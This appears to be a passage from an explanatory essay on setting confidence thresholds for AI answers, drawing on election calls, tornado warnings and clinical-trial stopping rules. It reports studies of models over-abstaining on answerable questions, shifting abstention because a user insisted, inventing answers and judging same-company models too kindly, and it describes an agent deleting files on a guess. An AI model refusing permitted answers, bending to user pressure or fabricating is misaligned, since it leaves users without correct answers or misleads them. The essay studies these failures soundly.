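The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask a model the same question more than once. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the answer was withheld. When the question stated no penalty, this cut GPT-5's errors from about 44 percent of questions to 14 percent. Its correct answers also fell, from 49 to 42 percent, so a ranking by accuracy would put the safer version lower.

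Asking the same question several times is a good way to catch a model inventing an answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when it was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. But repetition won't catch the error when an assistant reads last year's voting deadline on an old web page, because it will take the same wrong date from that page every time.

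The VNS score in Florida had the same weakness, since it covered little beyond sampling error. The problems of that night have close equivalents in AI systems:

| Florida in 2000 | AI equivalent | Would repeating the question reveal it? | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes from only 12 sample precincts | Chance differences between attempts | Yes | More attempts |
| No survey of absentee voters | A missing document | Not reliably | A list of the evidence the answer requires |
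| Wrong total from Volusia County | An outdated or mistaken page | No | A source that doesn't copy that page |
| Poor choice of past race | Calibration on the wrong kind of question | No | Calibration on several different sets |

Calibration training can cover some of these problems if the training questions include them. Damani's model was trained on questions with missing paragraphs, so it could learn to be less confident when the text didn't contain the answer, but its training didn't include paragraphs that were two years out of date. Adding examples of each known problem would help, but a developer can't include a problem that nobody has thought of.

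The remedy in the last row resembles Biemer's advice to use several past races. A developer could convert the model's confidence using several sets of questions and release the answer only if it passes under all of them. In Moon's test, the more cautious conversion might have blocked some bad answers. The system would answer fewer questions, which is reasonable when nobody knows which set resembles the user's question.

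### Is a second model a second opinion?

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how well one can check another, though asking a different company's model still seems like a better check than asking the same one twice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

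Some of this agreement is natural. People taking the same test would also share mistakes, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But the reason matters little to someone using agreement as confirmation. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. These models are now old, but if the pattern has continued, the best models of late 2026 may be especially poor checks on each other.

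To see what this does to a threshold, suppose two models are each right on 90 percent of questions with four options, and a system answers only when they agree:

| How often both are wrong | How often they then choose the same wrong option | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as if unrelated | 33% | 99.6% |
| 1%, as if unrelated | 60% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 60% | 96.6% |

A developer who assumed that the models' errors were unrelated would conclude that agreement meets the 99.5 percent standard, but the 60 percent figure alone is enough to bring it below that standard. Models that find the same questions hard will also be wrong together more often than chance predicts. The last row uses an invented figure of 5 percent for this, and with that figure about one agreed answer in 30 is wrong.

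Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A judge that makes the same error as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as correct. It also marks down a more accurate model for correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong. If a developer uses a model to label calibration questions, the confidence figures can contain the same mistakes as the answers.

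### A checker with its own data

AP avoided the second mistake in Florida because it had its own vote count, not because it had a second analyst looking at the VNS screen. An AI system could similarly have a checker that uses a different source from the answering model. The answering model would propose a conclusion, and the checker would look up the facts it depends on without seeing the proposed answer first. Separate software would apply the threshold and could block the answer.

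For a registration deadline, the checker could read the date on the state's official website and confirm that it applies to this year's election. If ChatGPT proposed an election result from AP's count, the checker could compare that count with others, as an analyst could before calling a close race. If the totals differed enough to change the required share substantially, the system would wait. The checker could also be a language model that reasons in a similar way, as long as its data are independent.

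The earlier scoring example shows how good the checker has to be. The system was 90 percent sure on 250 questions, so about 225 of its answers are right and 25 are wrong. Suppose the checker blocks 5 percent of the right answers, which leaves 214. With a penalty of 199 points for each wrong answer, the system scores 15 if one error gets through and falls below zero if two do. The checker must therefore catch at least 24 of the 25 errors. If it shares a fifth of the first model's mistakes, it misses five errors and the system scores −781.

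Computing will probably cost less than independent data. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on their whole experiment with the consistency check, or roughly 3 cents for each pair of answers and its check at early 2026 prices. But that check used no new data, and independent data can be expensive, as the networks found with their second vote count. A company that wants an independent source for medical or legal questions may have to pay experts to maintain one, and its users will wait longer for answers.

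A cheaper arrangement would use the checker only for answers that are close to the threshold or would do serious harm if wrong. The first rule depends on the model's own confidence, so it would miss a confident answer based on an outdated page. The system should therefore also send the checker a random sample of the answers that look safe. Those checks would cost money and usually find nothing, but they would show how often the model is wrong when its confidence is high.

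For some questions, an AI system has no second database to consult. If a person reports a headache and a stiff neck, a second medical model reading the same message has no more information than the first. The independent evidence is the person's temperature, which someone has to take.

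## When is a 99.5 percent standard the wrong one?

Suppose the person with the headache and stiff neck finds they also have a high fever. An assistant should now tell them to get medical help immediately, even though the chance of meningitis is still far below 99.5 percent. If it applied a decision desk's threshold to the diagnosis, it would stay silent until a laboratory confirmed the infection.

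Desks can use such a strict standard because elections are unusually convenient to predict. Officials announce a definite answer within weeks, and desks have decades of similar contests to learn from. More votes are usually on the way, and waiting for them does little harm. Many questions that people ask AI systems lack at least one of these advantages.

### What elections have that other questions lack

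Some questions never get an official answer. A manager might ask an assistant why sales fell in March. A price rise, a rival's new product and bad weather may all have contributed, and nobody will certify which mattered most. The assistant can't find out how often its explanations of this kind are right, so it has no basis for saying it is 99.5 percent sure of one. It can still apply a high standard to the facts behind the explanation, such as whether sales fell most in the shops nearest the rival.

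Other questions will have a definite answer but few precedents. If a lawyer asks how courts will interpret a law that took effect last month, the assistant has to base its confidence on how courts treated other laws. Moon's experiment with two sets of trivia questions showed how badly confidence can transfer from one kind of question to another. Desks have a milder version of this problem, as in 2018, when California counted far more of its ballots late than it had in earlier years.

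A 99.5 percent standard is the wrong one when no more evidence is coming. For example, a historian who has searched every archive might ask who wrote an unsigned letter from the 1780s, when the handwriting and phrasing make one author about 80 percent likely. A decision desk with an 80 percent favourite can wait for more votes, but an assistant held to 99.5 percent would never name the likely author. An assistant should be slow to assume that no more evidence is coming, though, because the user could often supply the missing fact.

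Waiting can also be dangerous. Suppose someone writes that everyone in the house has a headache that clears up outdoors. If the assistant thinks there is a 10 percent chance that carbon monoxide is the cause, it should tell them to leave the house now and call for help from outside.

The comparison with elections works best for routine questions whose answers can soon be checked against records. Suppose a company's AI agent must decide whether an invoice is unpaid before sending the debt to a collection agency. The next bank statement will show whether the customer paid, and the company has thousands of past invoices to calibrate on. A few days' delay does little harm, but a false accusation could drive the customer away, so a 99.5 percent threshold is reasonable.

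### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service issues a tornado warning when someone has sighted a tornado or radar indicates one (Congressional Research Service, *Tornadoes*, 2025). It issued 3,014 of these warnings in 2025, according to its director (Graham, 2026, in *From Vision to Value*). *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (Wolff, Goodnight and colleagues, 2025) gives a false-alarm ratio of 69 percent, meaning that no tornado followed about seven warnings in ten. At that rate, about 2,080 of the 2025 warnings were probably false alarms.

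This is close to what the government asks for. The official targets allow up to 71 percent of warnings to be false alarms and require a detection rate of at least 72 percent. The detection rate is the share of a tornado's time on the ground that a warning covered, averaged over all tornadoes. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) found in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* that the service had met the false-alarm target in nine of the latest 12 years they studied, but had consistently missed the detection target. NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* (2024) lists several yearly detection rates between 57 and 64 percent.

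The desks' formula for weighing the harm of a wrong call against the good of a correct one can justify both their 99.5 percent standard and tornado forecasters' lower one. A false tornado warning may send a family to the basement for half an hour, while a correct one may save their lives. If a correct warning does nine times as much good as a false one does harm, forecasters should issue a warning at a 10 percent chance of a tornado. For desks, a wrong call does far more harm than a correct one does good, so they should be much surer before making one.

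Forecasters appear to have raised their threshold for issuing warnings after a series of deadly tornadoes in 2011. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that false alarms, detection and advance notice all fell in 2012. Better forecasting should reduce false alarms without missing more tornadoes, so the service had probably become more reluctant to warn. Bewley and colleagues saw the same decline but couldn't establish its cause. A developer whose model makes fewer mistakes after an update should check whether it is only declining more questions.

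### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Forecasters worry that frequent false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, but the evidence conflicts. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29 percent higher when an area's false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. The Weather Service found that frequent sirens had desensitised people in Joplin, Missouri, before the 2011 tornado there, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

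However, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether they took protective action. About 30 percent of them lived in counties where every warning over five years had been a false alarm. Perhaps people did not react to the ratio because they did not know it, since they generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

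Death counts are more reliable evidence than people's own reports of what they did. But areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't adjust for. False alarms probably do weaken the response to later warnings, so they do more harm than making people spend half an hour in the basement. That is a reason to raise the threshold for warnings somewhat, but not to demand near-certainty.

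Weather Service forecasters reserve their strictest label, "tornado emergency," for cases where reliable sources have confirmed a tornado capable of catastrophic damage. Wolff and colleagues examined all 89 emergencies declared under the formal system between 2014 and 2023 and found only three false alarms, all for one storm in Arkansas. That error rate is still about seven times what a 99.5 percent standard allows. The emergencies also covered only 23 percent of tornadoes in the top three of the six strength categories. If forecasters had waited for this much certainty before issuing any warning, most of those tornadoes would have struck without one.

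### Clinical trials that stop early

In a clinical trial, as in an election count, the data arrive gradually. But waiting can harm patients, since half of them may be receiving the worse treatment. Researchers can therefore often stop a trial early, though only on stronger evidence than they would need at the end.

The O'Brien-Fleming rule is a common way to set these limits. Researchers score the difference between the treatments the way VNS scored a candidate's lead. The limit at each look is the final limit divided by the square root of the share of the data collected so far. With a quarter of the data, the score has to reach twice the final limit.

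*Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* compares this rule with others, including the Pocock rule, which uses the same limit at every look. For five evenly spaced looks and an overall 5 percent risk of a false finding, the minimum scores are:

| Share of the data collected | O'Brien-Fleming | Pocock |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.56 | 2.41 |
| 40% | 3.23 | 2.41 |
| 60% | 2.63 | 2.41 |
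| 80% | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| 100% | 2.04 | 2.41 |

Like the Pocock limit, VNS's required score stayed the same all night, and Gore's score of 3.2 exceeded it with votes from only 12 sample precincts. Under the O'Brien-Fleming limits in the table, a score of 3.2 would justify stopping only once about 41 percent of the data had arrived. VNS also had exit polls, so it's hard to say what share of its data had arrived, but the O'Brien-Fleming limits would probably have delayed the call.

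Strict early limits add little to a study's maximum size. According to *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early look under O'Brien-Fleming limits increased it by between 0.4 and 3.8 percent. This may help explain the rule's popularity. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* found that 27 of the 44 trials that reported a stopping rule used O'Brien-Fleming limits or a close imitation.

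The rule controls the risk of finding a benefit that doesn't exist, but researchers can still overstate a real one. A treatment's measured benefit goes up and down by chance as results accumulate, and a trial is most likely to cross its limit during what *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* calls a "random high".

Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, measured this by simulating a million trials, each with one early look under the O'Brien-Fleming rule. In the 47,174 that stopped early, the treatment typically appeared to reduce the risk of a bad outcome by 55 percent, but the true reduction was typically 39 percent. The treatment was harmful in fewer than 1 percent of the trials that stopped early. Raising the minimum score from 2 to 3 barely reduced the exaggeration, while collecting more data reduced it much more. The results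 fit an earlier comparison of 91 real trials that had stopped early with similar trials that hadn't.

A stopping rule can therefore be reliable about which treatment is better but not about how much better it is. A desk needs to know only who won, but people often ask AI systems for the size of an effect. Suppose an agent tests two versions of a shop's checkout page. It stops as soon as it is 99.5 percent sure that the new page sells more, and reports a 20 percent increase in sales. The new page is probably better, but the true increase is probably below 20 percent. If the shop plans to base spending on that figure, the agent should keep the test running.

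### What does too much caution cost?

Users can complain about a wrong answer, but they may never know that a system withheld a correct one. In Moon's results for small models, raising the filter's target from 50 to 90 percent removed about 29 correct answers and 13 wrong ones per 100 questions. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

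The trade-off was much better for GPT-5 when Kalai and colleagues withheld its inconsistent answers, which avoided about four wrong answers for each correct one lost. The comparison is loose because the models and questions were different, but it suggests that caution sacrifices fewer correct answers for each error avoided when a system can tell which of its answers are doubtful.

Some models' caution depends on things other than evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested how often models abstained when the conversation already contained a claim about the answer. When a user insisted on the claim and the evidence was neutral, abstention rose by 41 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss and by 21 points for Qwen3.5. When the claim came from a confident earlier assistant reply instead, Gemma's abstention fell by 32 points.

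Abstaining may be the right response to neutral evidence, but the model said "I can't tell" partly because of how the user asked, and the user's insistence didn't make the evidence any weaker. The researchers point out that the insisting user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so that request may have affected the answer as much as the insistence did.

Models can also be made to withhold answers they would otherwise give. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed the internal states of five models toward abstaining. Four of the models then declined outright to answer 83 to 97 percent of answerable questions, compared with 1 to 6 percent after a random push. A developer who trains a model to be cautious could cause a milder version of this by accident.

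A model can be too cautious on some subjects and too bold on others. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but that some almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Telling a model to hedge more everywhere would make its overly cautious answers worse and might not fix its overly bold ones.

Hedges also stop being informative when they appear on every answer. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. If it adds "this may be wrong" to all of them, users can't tell which to check. If it adds the warning to only 100 answers, and half of those are wrong, users know which to check first, and the answers without a warning are right about 94 percent of the time.

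### A guess with a label

An AI system can give a probability when the evidence doesn't justify a flat statement. It can tell the historian that one author is about 80 percent likely to have written the letter, and say that a particular person definitely wrote it only when it has reached a much higher threshold. The New York Times relies on the same distinction between a labelled guess and a call when it publishes its needle.

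The Weather Service uses graded alerts for tornadoes. It issues a watch when conditions favour tornadoes, typically for six to eight hours, and can escalate to a warning and, very rarely, an emergency. It can also give early estimates to people who know how to use them. *2025 In a Flash* (2025), a report by the government's National Severe Storms Laboratory, describes how forecasters used a new model to alert first responders in Missouri more than two hours before a strong tornado.

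Stating the uncertainty may even make people more willing to act. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found people were more likely to trust and follow winter weather warnings that included a probability.

Models may need training to give useful guesses, though. When the researchers pushed Qwen 3.5 toward abstaining, it often abstained and attempted an answer in the same reply. But 173 of these 180 replies rejected the question's premise instead of offering a hedged answer. The experiment wasn't designed to produce labelled guesses, so it doesn't show that models can't give them.

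A labelled guess is safe only if people take notice of the label. Suppose a wrong answer does 199 times as much harm as a correct one does good when people treat it as certain. People who heed the label check the answer before relying on it, so for them a wrong guess does only as much harm as a correct one does good. The system should then offer a guess only above these levels of confidence:

| People who ignore the label | Minimum confidence for a guess |
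|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% |
| Half | 99% |
| All | 99.5% |

If one person in ten ignores the label, the system still needs to be at least 95 percent sure. Labels reduce the required certainty more when mistakes are less serious. If a wrong answer taken as certain does only nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, and one person in ten still ignores the label, the system needs to be at least 64 percent sure.

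No one knows what share of people ignore such labels, and it surely varies with the wording and the question. It is unlikely to be zero, since broadcasters dropped their qualifiers in 2000 and people in Sunnie Kim's experiment still accepted some wrong medical answers that began with a hedge. A developer should measure that share for dangerous subjects before relying on labels there.

The label gives no protection if software acts on the guess before anyone reads it. Suppose one agent marks 2,000 files as "probably unused, 90 percent", and a second agent treats that mark as a call and deletes them all. Even if the first agent is well calibrated, the company loses about 200 files that it needed.

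Uncertainty also accumulates when agents build on each other's guesses. If a plan depends on five guesses that are each 90 percent likely to be right, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five are right is only 59 percent. If an agent passes on its conclusion without the probability, the next agent can't tell how uncertain that conclusion is.

A developer can therefore set a threshold for each action as well as for each statement. The second agent could refuse to delete a file below 99.5 percent confidence but move it to an archive at 90 percent, because the company can restore an archived file. The right threshold can also be very low. An agent connected to a carbon monoxide detector should sound the alarm at a 10 percent chance of danger, without waiting for a person to read its estimate.
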